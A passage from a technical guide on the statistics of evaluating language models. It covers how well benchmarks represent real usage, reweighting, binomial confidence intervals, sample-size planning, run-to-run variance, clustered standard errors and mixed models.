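The broadest comparison of test sets with real work covers agents, AI systems that act in an environment such as a web browser. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match a sample of the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks to occupations in a US government database. Computing and mathematics dominated the benchmarks but account for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the matched examples and legal work 0.3%, although the researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. They suspect that benchmark creators favour tasks that are easy to specify and check.

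Employment has the same weakness as doctor visits when used as a reference. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude usage. A benchmark suite with a lot of programming therefore represents Claude's users better than it represents American workers. Management accounts for about 4% of Claude sessions, so benchmarks seem to under-represent it relative to both usage and employment.

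Counting the kinds of work that have a benchmark can also overstate how well benchmarks cover that work. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched 452 public benchmarks to the 41 general work activities in the same government database, and found at least one benchmark for 24 of them. The other 17 are physical and managerial activities. It lists only two benchmarks for "developing objectives and strategies," and one is a bar exam for lawyers. A company would learn little from that exam about how often a model gives bad strategic advice.

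Similar mismatches occur within a single subject. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that climate benchmarks focus on science and fact lookup, while users more often want practical knowledge and structured explanations. For general use, *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) argues that public benchmarks favour code, mathematics and recall over tasks such as adjusting the tone of a text. However, the same paper cites Anthropic data in which nearly two-thirds of high-use prompts asked for technical assistance, so whether benchmarks contain too much code depends on which provider's users the test is meant to represent.

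AI companies now publish enough usage data for a rough check of whether test sets contain the tasks users bring. In Anthropic's June report, explanations were the most common output of Claude conversations (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. These figures exclude Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the leading uses of ChatGPT were practical guidance, writing and seeking information, while making or analysing images and other media accounted for 7.8% of messages. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* excludes business accounts and the company's coding product, so it probably under-represents business and technical use. A developer with a different product needs its own log or, failing that, a public collection of chats such as WildChat.

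### Reweighting to the deployment mix

If a test set contains the right kinds of task in the wrong proportions, the tester can correct the estimate by weighting each kind's error rate by its share of real use. This correction requires no new test cases, and it raised the estimate in the opening example from 1.2% to 3.6%.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. If the shares pₖ are known and type k has nₖ test cases and error rate eₖ, the standard error of the reweighted estimate is √(Σ pₖ² eₖ(1 − eₖ)/nₖ). In the example this is 1.4 percentage points, about four times the original 0.34. Almost all of it comes from the 40 long-document prompts, which now carry 30% of the weight. The reweighted estimate is still much less biased than the original. A tester who knows the shares beforehand can avoid most of this loss of precision by running more long-document prompts from the start, which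 is the idea behind stratified designs.

Reweighting is only possible if the benchmark's publisher reports results by type. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, a philosophical analysis of how people argue from test scores to real use, Reynolds (2026) points out that an average can erase differences that later users of the result will need. A company whose customers mostly send long documents could not work out its own error rate from the 1.2% average, but could do so from the rates for each type, 0.8% and 10%.

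The weights also go out of date. On 14 April 2026 and on the 15th, the US filing deadline, tax questions to Claude were about eight times as common as on an average day in May. A developer who logged only those two days would give tax about eight times its normal weight. Personal use rises from around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Other changes last longer. A March report by Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic on its chat service in November 2025 to 19% in February.

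Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared English WildChat prompts from different periods and places, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for very different sets of text and 1 for identical ones. Prompts from earlier and later periods scored 0.54 on average, and prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, scored 0.05. When tested on one set of prompts, models trained on a different set lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons, on average, to models trained on the matching set. Because this result concerns the choice of training data, it doesn't show how much a finished model's error rate would change as its users change. It does suggest that weights based on last year's prompts, or another country's, are unsafe to reuse without checking.

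### Task types the test leaves out

Reweighting requires test cases of every task type that users bring. If a type has none, its error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Suppose the tested types make up 90% of traffic and the model fails on exactly 1% of that traffic. Those failures add 0.9 × 1%, or 0.9 percentage points, to the overall error rate. The other 10% of traffic adds nothing if the model never fails there and 10 points if it always does, so the overall error rate is between 0.9% and 10.9%.

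If a share m of traffic is untested and the error rate on the rest is e, the overall rate lies between (1 − m)e and (1 − m)e + m. This range has width m no matter how many cases the tester runs on the other tasks. With a 1% error rate on tested tasks, a developer who wants to guarantee an overall rate of 2% or less can leave only about 1% of traffic untested. Based on OpenAI's figures for messages, a test of ChatGPT with no multimedia tasks would leave a range at least 7.8 percentage points wide.

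Few models fail at everything outside their test set, so the upper end is usually far too pessimistic. A tester can narrow the range by assuming, for example, that the model fails on at most 5% of the untested tasks, which puts the overall rate between 0.9% and 1.4%. The tester should report the assumption next to the result, because the test provides no evidence for it.

Testing the missing tenth is better, and it takes few cases. Suppose the developer draws 50 cases at random from that traffic and the model fails on two. The estimated error rate there is 4%, which brings the overall estimate to 1.3%. The 4% is imprecise, with a standard error of 2.8 points, but this adds only 0.28 points to the uncertainty of the overall rate because this traffic is a tenth of the total. The developer would learn far more from these 50 cases than from another 5,000 of the kind already tested.

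### When the same type has a different error rate

Reweighting also assumes that the error rate within each type is the same in the test as in real use. This is the transportability assumption again, applied to a frequency instead of a drug's effect. It is more plausible when the types are narrow. For example, the error rate is more likely to be stable for "questions about a child's medicine dose" than for "health". But a test set that covers every broad type may have no cases for many narrow ones.

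Test tasks and user tasks can share a label but differ greatly. Reynolds gives the example of a model that answers legal questions well when the relevant text is supplied. Its success fits "good at legal reasoning" and "good at answering legal questions from a supplied text" equally well. These descriptions predict different results when a lawyer asks the model to find current cases and write a memo, and the tester can't find out which is right by asking more questions with supplied texts. Reynolds also cites a study that found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries to commercial legal research tools, which vendors had advertised as free of hallucinations because of how they were built.

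Test prompts that leave out a user's history may understate how often a model gives risky answers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a language model rate the safety of ChatGPT's health answers in conversations they had collected, first with only the last few turns and then with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. With the profile, the share of conversations rated as containing a high-risk answer rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Fitness advice was rated among the safest types without the profile but among the riskiest once the grader knew about the user's medical conditions. A benchmark with the right share of fitness questions would still miss this risk if its imaginary users had no medical history. The size of the effect is uncertain because the ratings came from a model rather than doctors.

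Real conversations can give biased estimates in the same way if they are selected for a reason related to the outcome. In the PRISM simulation, Kawano and colleagues deliberately over-sampled responses that users had rejected, and the estimates were biased on average across 63 separate domains. Weighting the domains correctly would not have removed this bias, because the over-sampling happened within domains.

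When the researchers sampled 5% of the responses in the simulation, the correlation between being in the sample and the user's satisfaction was only 0.029 in absolute value, which produces about as much bias as a typical online opt-in survey. For any sample, the error of the unweighted mean is ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ, where ρ is that correlation, f is the fraction sampled and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population. With ρ at 0.029 and f at 5%, the error is 0.13 standard deviations, which is also the typical error of a simple random sample of about 60 cases. If a developer selected 5% of a log in this way and got 2,000 conversations, they would learn about as much about the average from grading all 2,000 as from grading 60 drawn at random.

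Larger samples make this worse in one respect, because the confidence interval shrinks around the wrong number. Suppose a model fails in 5% of conversations, and failed conversations are twice as likely as others to reach a grader because customers complain. Failures will then make up about 9.5% of the graded cases. A typical 95% interval runs from 3.8% to 15.3% with 100 cases, from 7.7% to 11.3% with 1,000, and from 8.9% to 10.1% with 10,000. Only the interval from the smallest sample contains the true rate. The statistician Meng named this the Big Data Paradox in 2018.

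Kawano and colleagues warn that a developer can't use the graded cases alone to detect the problem or confirm that a correction has worked. The developer needs a sample selected in a different way. In this example, 500 conversations drawn at random from the same log would typically give an interval of about 3% to 7%, which is wider than the interval from 10,000 complaint-driven cases but contains the true rate.

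## Confidence intervals and sample size for a single error rate

A tester who has a random sample from the right population can estimate the error rate and calculate how far off the estimate is likely to be. In the simplest case, the sample consists of n independent cases, each either an error or not. If x of them are errors, the estimated error rate is p̂ = x/n. When the true rate is p, the chance of exactly x errors is C(n, x) pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x cases out of n. This is the binomial distribution, and every method below uses it or an approximation to it.

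Independence means that an error in one case doesn't make an error in another more likely. Benchmarks often violate this assumption, which can make their intervals far too narrow. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found that 95% intervals from 100 maths problems contained the true score 99% of the time when each problem came from a different template, but only 51% of the time when all 100 came from ten templates.

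### Four ways to calculate an interval

The textbook method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws has an approximately normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The 95% interval is p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with z = 1.96. This is called the Wald interval, and it produced the "1.2%, plus or minus 0.7" in the opening example. For any fixed error rate, its interval coverage (the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true rate) approaches 95% as n grows, but this doesn't guarantee any level of coverage at a particular sample size. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, point out that for any fixed n, interval coverage falls towards zero as the true rate does.

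The weak point is the standard error, which the Wald method calculates from p̂. If p̂ happens to be too low, the standard error is usually too small as well. The Wilson interval avoids this by taking each possible true rate p in turn and checking whether p̂ lies within z standard errors of it, using the standard error that p itself implies, √(p(1 − p)/n). The rates that pass this check form the interval

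(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The centre of the 95% Wilson interval is roughly the error rate the tester would get after adding two errors and two correct answers to the data. The interval's coverage is also approximate, but it usually stays much closer to 95% than the Wald interval's does.

Clopper and Pearson's method uses the binomial distribution directly. The upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer errors would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the rate at which x or more would have a 2.5% chance. Software calculates both from the beta distribution. The lower limit is B(0.025; x, n − x + 1) and the upper limit is B(0.975; x + 1, n − x), where B(q; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has a share q of its probability. When x is 0, the lower limit is 0. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time,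 whatever the rate and the sample size. This guarantee makes the interval wider, and Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" for anyone who doesn't need a strict guarantee.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a beta prior distribution for the error rate, with both parameters equal to ½, and updates it with the data. The limits are B(0.025; x + ½, n − x + ½) and B(0.975; x + ½, n − x + ½), except that the lower limit is 0 when there are no errors. If the prior is right, the true rate lies between the limits with 95% probability. This doesn't guarantee 95% coverage in repeated samples, but coverage averaged over all possible true rates is very close to 95%, even for small n. The Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval.

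The four methods give these 95% intervals:

| | 0 errors in 100 | 2 errors in 200 | 12 errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −0.38% to 2.38% | 0.53% to 1.87% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.70% | 0.27% to 3.57% | 0.69% to 2.09% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.62% | 0.12% to 3.57% | 0.62% to 2.09% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 2.47% | 0.21% to 3.17% | 0.66% to 2.02% |

With no errors in 100 cases, p̂ is 0, so the Wald standard error is 0 and the interval has no width. This wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails. A model that fails 2% of the time has a 13% chance of making no errors in 100 cases.

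With 2 errors in 200, the Wald interval includes negative rates, which a tester can cut off at zero. The more serious problem is that its upper limit of 2.4% is too low. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals both have an upper limit of 3.6%.

The Jeffreys upper limit of 2.47% for a sample with no errors is also too low. If the true rate were 2.6%, about 7% of samples would contain no errors, and all of their intervals would miss the true rate. Brown and colleagues recommend using the Clopper-Pearson upper limit in this case.

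### The rule of three

A developer who finds no errors in n cases usually wants only an upper bound on the error rate. If the error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, because at any higher rate finding no errors would be even less likely. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

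This is the rule of three. After 100 cases without an error the bound is 3% (2.95% without the approximations), and after 1,000 it is 0.3%. A developer who wants to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 cases without an error, which is where Schons's figure of 3,000 attempts came from. The Clopper-Pearson limit in the table is higher, at 3.6%, because a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate on each side. The corresponding two-sided rule is 3.7/n.

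The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one error and 6.3/n after two. A developer who tests 3,000 cases and finds one error can claim only that the rate is below about 0.16%, or 1 in 630.

*Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) notes that the Wilson method's coverage looks better for two-sided intervals than for one-sided bounds. With no errors in 100, the one-sided Wilson bound is 2.6%, lower than the exact bound of 2.95%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) rates the one-sided Jeffreys bound well in general, but in this example it is only 1.9%. The exact bound seems the safest choice for claiming that a failure rate is below some limit, because slightly overstating the rate is usually better than understating it.

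### Is the textbook interval good enough?

AI researchers disagree about whether to use the Wald interval. Miller recommends calculating standard errors from the central limit theorem and multiplying them by 1.96, and thinks this works for any evaluation with "a large number of questions". Miller considers bootstrapping (estimating uncertainty by resampling the data many times) unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated.

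Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many evaluations now have too few questions for intervals based on the central limit theorem. Specialised benchmarks are expensive to write and often have only tens or hundreds of questions per task. On a 20-question test of tool use, some Wald intervals had zero width and others extended outside the 0–100% range.

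They tested the methods on simulated evaluations, where they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They calculated intervals by each method, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds, and the results barely changed.

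With 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals missed the true rate in 7.5% of datasets instead of the expected 5%. Bootstrap intervals also missed the true rate too often. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior had coverage close to the stated confidence level even for the smallest datasets.

The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all success rates from 0 to 1, and it can be much larger when errors are rare. Only about one draw in 50 was below 1% or above 99%, the range in which developers who test for rare errors work. If the true error rate is 1%, the Wald interval from 100 cases contains it only 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of samples have no errors.

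Adding cases doesn't steadily fix this. In an example from Brown and colleagues with a true rate of 0.5%, the Wald interval's coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 cases, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one error, which make up about 15% of the total. The interval from such a sample just reaches 0.5% at 591 cases but stops just short of it at 592. At 592 cases, nearly all the intervals that miss the true rate come from samples with zero or one error. These intervals lie below the true rate, so they make the system look safer than it is. Even at 1,876 cases, coverage drops to 89.8%.

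For a benchmark score well away from 0 and 100%, the choice of method matters much less. In Miller's invented example, a model scores 83.6% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The Wald interval for this score is 77.9% to 89.3%, and the Wilson interval is 77.2% to 88.5%. Few decisions would depend on that difference, but the choice of method would matter much more with one or two errors in about the same number of cases.

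The two papers disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Both want evaluations to report uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues accept the central limit theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and Miller requires a large number of questions without saying how many. Bowyer and colleagues don't set a minimum either, although their subtitle warns against the method for "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". They think the minimum depends too much on context for anyone to know it in advance.

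The remaining disagreement is about which method should be the default, and Bowyer and colleagues have the better case. The Wilson interval, like the Wald interval, needs only x and n, and it performs no worse in large samples. Computing time isn't an obstacle either, since even their slowest Bayesian method took about 200 milliseconds. For low error rates, the number of errors is a better guide than the number of cases to whether the Wald interval is reliable. But even in large samples that meet a common textbook condition, at least ten expected errors, the Wald interval's coverage can be as low as 90.5%, compared with 93.8% for Wilson.

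### Evidence from classifier tests

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, compared the same intervals for programs that classify texts, including language models. One common measure is recall, the share of the real instances of a category that the classifier finds. A recall of 95% is an error rate of 5% among those instances, so the binomial formulas apply unchanged.

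When the true accuracy was 95% (an error rate of 5%), the Wald interval's coverage was 66% with 20 cases and 40% with 10. At that error rate, about 60% of samples of ten contain no errors, and each of them gives an interval of zero width that misses the true value. The ordinary bootstrap did no better, because resampling ten correct answers can only produce ten correct answers. The Wilson interval's coverage was never below 89%, and the Clopper-Pearson interval's was always at least 95%.

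Recall is estimated only from the real instances, so samples are often small. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a monitoring program catches harmful answers, and 1% of answers are harmful. Labelling 3,000 answers would yield about 30 harmful ones. In Anglin's example of a recall of 88% on 30 instances, the Wald interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%. With 300 instances, the intervals are nearly the same, at 84.3% to 91.7% (Wald) and 83.8% to 91.2% (Wilson).

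Anglin recommends the Agresti-Coull interval as the default. It adds two errors and two correct answers to the data and applies the Wald formula. The method is easy to remember, and its coverage in the simulations never fell below 92.5%. However, the simulations for independent cases didn't include error rates below 5%. With no errors in 100 cases, the Agresti-Coull upper limit is 4.6%, one percentage point above the Clopper-Pearson limit. A developer with a low error rate would therefore do better with the Wilson interval.

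### How many cases for a given precision

A tester can also choose the precision first and solve the Wald formula for the number of cases. The formula's weaknesses matter less here, as long as the chosen precision is high enough to require a sample with a good number of errors.

For low error rates, the margin of error should be relative to the rate. A margin of half a percentage point is precise for a rate of 10% but useless for a rate of 0.1%. When nothing is known about the rate, planners commonly assume 50% and choose a fixed margin. A margin of 4 percentage points then requires 600 cases. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) shows that if the true rate is 0.1%, the Wald interval from 600 cases contains it only 45% of the time.

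To estimate p to within a fraction ε of its value, the tester sets the half-width of the interval equal to εp:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = εp, so n = 1.96² × (1 − p)/(ε²p).

For a rate of 1% and a margin of 20% of that rate (0.8% to 1.2%), n is 3.84 × 0.99/(0.04 × 0.01), or about 9,500. The table gives rounded figures for other rates and margins:

| True error rate | Within 50% | Within 20% | Within 10% |
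|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,500 | 9,500 | 38,000 |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 96,000 | 380,000 |
| 0.01% | 150,000 | 960,000 | 3.8 million |
| Expected errors | 15 | 96 | 384 |

The last row comes from multiplying n by p. When p is small, the expected number of errors is about 3.84/ε², whatever the rate. To estimate any low error rate to within 20%, a tester therefore needs to find about 96 errors, which takes more cases when errors are rarer. The 12 errors in the opening example give a margin of about 56%.

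At one minute per answer, a human grader would need about 160 hours to grade 9,500 answers and 1,600 hours to grade 96,000. At a true rate of 0.01%, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need eight years. Simple random sampling with human grading is therefore practical for an error rate of 1%, but hardly for one of 0.01%. Estimating a rate that low requires methods designed for rare failures.

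McGrath and Burke suggest choosing a margin between 10% and 50% of the rate. They found that the interval methods perform similarly once the sample is large enough to meet such a target. This is because the target rules out samples with very few errors, where the Wald interval does worst.

The methods still require different sample sizes when the tester sets strict criteria. For a true rate of 1%, McGrath and Burke found the sample size beyond which each method keeps its margin of error at no more than 50% of the rate and its interval coverage between 94% and 96%. Wilson needed 2,600 cases, Agresti-Coull 4,100, Wald 8,000 and Clopper-Pearson 10,000. Clopper-Pearson needs the most because its coverage is often above 96%, which might be acceptable to a cautious tester.

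The formula requires a guess at the rate the tester is trying to measure. If the tester plans for 1% and the true rate is 0.25%, the 9,500 cases will contain about 24 errors, and the margin will be about 40% of the rate instead of 20%. The tester can base a reasonable guess on results from a previous model or an earlier study.

The FDA's partway check of event rates, which trial designers make without comparing the treatments, works less well in a test of a single model. The event rate is the result of that test, so checking it shows the tester how the model is doing. A separate pilot sample avoids this problem if the tester fixes the main sample size before looking at any of the main results.

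### Precision and power

Drug companies set a trial's sample size by its *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference of a stated size. A calculation based on precision instead uses a margin of error and a confidence level. Both calculations also require a guess at the underlying rates.

A test can be large enough to show that a new model is better than the old one while leaving the new model's error rate quite uncertain. For example, a sample of 1,900 prompts per model is enough to detect a halving of the error rate from 2.4% to 1.2%, but the estimate of the new model's rate would have a margin of error of about 0.5 percentage points, or 41% of the rate. Estimating that rate to within 20% of its value would take 7,900 prompts.

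Miller suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000 questions, based on a power calculation for comparing two models. In the calculation, both models answer the same questions, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points, with a 5% risk of a false positive. This takes 969 questions under Miller's assumptions about how much the difference in scores varies between questions. A sample of 1,000 is reasonable for comparing scores, but it would measure a 1% error rate only to within about 0.6 percentage points.

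Power is still useful for a single error rate when a developer has to show that it is below a limit. Under Zhao's illustrative rule for the billing chatbot, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate must be below 2.5%. The smallest test that could show this has 119 conversations and allows no failures. But a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1.2%, less than half the limit, would pass only 24% of the time. With 680 conversations and up to ten failures allowed, it would pass about 80% of the time. In either test, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 2.5% has just under a 5% chance of passing, so the larger sample gives a good chatbot a better chance of passing without making it easier for a bad one to pass.

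## Variability between prompts, repeated runs and related cases

The binomial formulas assume that every case is an independent draw with a single outcome. But language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can fail on a prompt in one run and succeed in the next. Cases also come in groups that tend to fail together, such as the answers in one conversation. A tester who ignores this may collect many answers that add almost no information.

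### Variance between prompts and between runs

Suppose the model fails on prompt i with probability xᵢ. The error rate is the average of these probabilities over all prompts, and Var(x) measures how much they differ from prompt to prompt. The outcome of a single run also varies around xᵢ, with variance σᵢ² = xᵢ(1 − xᵢ). If a tester draws n prompts at random, runs each one K times and averages the results, the variance of the estimated error rate is

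(Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]/K) / n,

where E[σᵢ²] is the average run-to-run variance. As Miller points out, more prompts reduce both parts of the variance, while more runs of the same prompts reduce only the run-to-run part.

In Miller's earlier example, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σᵢ²] is 1/6. Running each prompt twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third. Four runs cut it by half, and six cut it by five-ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the 1/12 from the choice of prompts remains.

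Rare errors can behave very differently from this example. A model with a 1% error rate might have a 1% chance of failing on each prompt, in which case repeating a prompt is as informative as testing a new one. Or it might always fail on 1% of prompts and never on the others, in which case repeating a prompt adds no information. A tester who runs each prompt once can't distinguish these two models, because the variance of each result is 0.01 × 0.99 for both.

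The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the single-run variance that comes from differences between prompts. It is 1/3 in Miller's example, and 0 and 1 for the two models with a 1% error rate. Running each prompt K times multiplies the variance by (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K, which is never less than ρ.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured ρ by running most models 64 times on each question. ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test for agents that use tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. Repeats could remove up to 70% of the variance for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, where ρ was 0.30, but at most 23% for GPT-5 on the easiest, where ρ was 0.77.

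### When to buy new prompts and when to buy repeats

If running a new prompt takes no more resources than repeating an old one, the tester should run every prompt once. For a fixed number of answers B = nK, the variance of the estimate is Var(x)/n + E[σᵢ²]/B, which is smallest when n is as large as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 answers and five times as much variance between prompts as between runs. The standard error is 68% lower with 100 prompts run four times each than with 10 prompts run 40 times each. Running 400 prompts once each would lower it by a further 47%.

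Repeats make sense when new prompts are expensive. If obtaining a prompt costs c times as much as running and grading one answer, the best number of runs is about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). With ρ at 1/3, an expert-written prompt that costs ten times as much as an answer justifies four or five runs. A prompt from a usage log costs almost nothing to obtain, so one run is usually enough. On a fixed benchmark, repeats are the only way to gain precision. In a 2026 engineering blog post, the job-search company Indeed recommended that testers start with three or five runs per prompt if they can afford them.

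Repeated runs of the same prompt are not independent cases, and counting them as if they were makes the standard error too small. Mustahsan and colleagues give a correct formula, but also one that makes this mistake by dividing p(1 − p) by the total number of answers. GPT-4o got 6.6% of answers right on the 26 hardest GAIA questions, with 64 runs per question. The incorrect formula gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, but accounting for ρ raises it to about 2.7 points for accuracy on similar questions in general.

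A simple correct method is to average the runs of each prompt and calculate the standard error from those averages. Bootstrapping also works in reasonably large samples if the tester resamples whole prompts with all their runs. In Indeed's simulation of a system with 70% accuracy, 200 prompts and five runs each, 95.2% of the intervals from this bootstrap contained the true accuracy. Resampling the runs within each prompt as well made the intervals too wide, and 98.9% contained it. None did when the analysts scored only the most common of the five answers, because this measures the accuracy of a majority vote, which is higher than that of a single answer.

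Lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choice is, can reduce run-to-run variance without extra runs, but Miller advises against it unless users will get the model at that temperature. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. In another example, the average score also changes, from 67% to 75%. For multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning, a tester can use the probability that the model assigns to the correct option as the score, which removes run-to-run variance without changing the model's behaviour.

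The wording of a prompt also adds variance. Messing, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), separates variation due to items, prompt wordings and repeated runs, all of which averaging can reduce. But a tester cannot learn how choices such as the temperature or the scoring method affect the result by repeating runs with the same choices. Messing recommends reporting how much the estimate changes when the tester varies them.

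### Related cases and the design effect

Answers from the same conversation share a user, a topic and often an earlier mistake. If a tester grades m answers from each randomly drawn conversation, and ρ is now the correlation between the outcomes of two answers in the same conversation, the variance is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The *design effect* is the variance under the actual design divided by the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. Suppose a developer grades 5,000 answers, ten from each of 500 conversations, and the correlation between answers in the same conversation, ρ, is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 5,000 answers give about the same precision as 1,350 independent ones. For an error rate of 5%, the margin of error is 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.6. Grading more answers from the same 500 conversations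 cannot raise the equivalent number of independent answers above 500/0.3, or about 1,670.

Variation in conversation length increases the design effect. When lengths vary, the m in the formula is roughly the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths. In a log with 900 conversations of two answers and 100 of twenty, the average length is 3.8 answers, but m is 11.5. With ρ at 0.3, the design effect is 4.1, rather than the 1.8 calculated from the average length.

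A tester doesn't have to know ρ. Miller's *clustered standard error* starts from the usual variance and adds the products of deviations for every pair of cases in the same group:

SE² = SE²(usual) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where s is the score of a case, s̄ is the average score and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different cases within each group. A product is positive when both cases score above average or both below. If related cases tend to succeed and fail together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

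Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains each maths problem in ten languages. Squaring the ratio of the standard errors gives the design effect:

| | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE / usual SE | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
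| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but provides almost three times as much information. If the groups within each benchmark were equal in size, ρ would be about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. A ρ of 0.3, as in the conversation example, is therefore plausible, but a developer should estimate it from their own log.

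Researchers who randomise whole hospitals or villages use the same design effect to plan their trials. Patients in the same hospital are usually only slightly alike, with correlations often below 0.05, but each hospital supplies many patients. With 100 patients per hospital, a correlation of 0.02 triples the variance. AI test sets tend to have smaller groups with higher correlations.

The group should be whatever the tester drew at random. If a developer draws 200 users and grades all their conversations, the group is the user, because one user's conversations may reflect the same unusual habits. Grouping by conversation would make the confidence interval too narrow.

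### What mixed models add

A *mixed model* estimates the variance between questions and the performance of each AI model together. A common version for right-or-wrong answers is

log-odds that AI model j answers question i correctly = aⱼ + bᵢ.

Here aⱼ is a fixed number for each AI model, and bᵢ describes how easy question i is. The analyst assumes the bᵢ come from a normal distribution and estimates its variance from the data. For grouped questions, the analyst adds a random term for each group.

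In NIST AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy and also estimated each question's difficulty. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the language models. The difficulty labels that question writers had assigned were only weakly related to difficulty for AI.

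The variance estimates can also help a tester decide whether to repeat questions or add new ones. According to NIST, a group of AI models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about spotting invalid logical arguments. On the table task, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but their performance varied more between questions. A tester would therefore gain more from repeats on the logic task and from new questions on the table task.

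A mixed model can change a study's conclusion. *GSM-Symbolic* generated 50 variants of each of 100 school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. It reported that 25 AI models did worse on the variants and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. But the 5,000 variants aren't independent, because each set of 50 comes from the same problem. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with a random effect for each original problem, and found a significant change in only eight. The variants also contained larger numbers, and after allowing for this, only four of the eight changes were still significant. With only 100 original problems, the retest can't rule out a modest drop in the other 12 models.

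The extra precision depends on the usual model's assumption that every pair of questions in a group is equally correlated, with the same correlation in all groups. Mandujano Reyes (2026) shows in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that the mixed model's standard error matches Miller's clustered one under this assumption. If the two differ on real data, questions are probably more closely related in some groups than in others, and Miller's standard error is safer because it doesn't need the assumption.

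The assumption that question effects are normally distributed is harder to check. Analysts often plot the estimated effects against the values expected from a normal distribution and look for a straight line. *A graphical approach to assess the goodness-of-fit of random-effects linear models*, a medical statistics paper, reports that the estimated effects tend to have a single peak even when the true ones have two or more, so the plot can look straight when the assumption is wrong. Another medical paper, *Assessing the impact of variance heterogeneity and misspecification in mixed-effects location-scale models*, reports that assuming the wrong distribution usually has little effect on estimates from linear mixed models. That is less reassuring for rare errors, because the AI may fail every time on a few prompts and never on most others.

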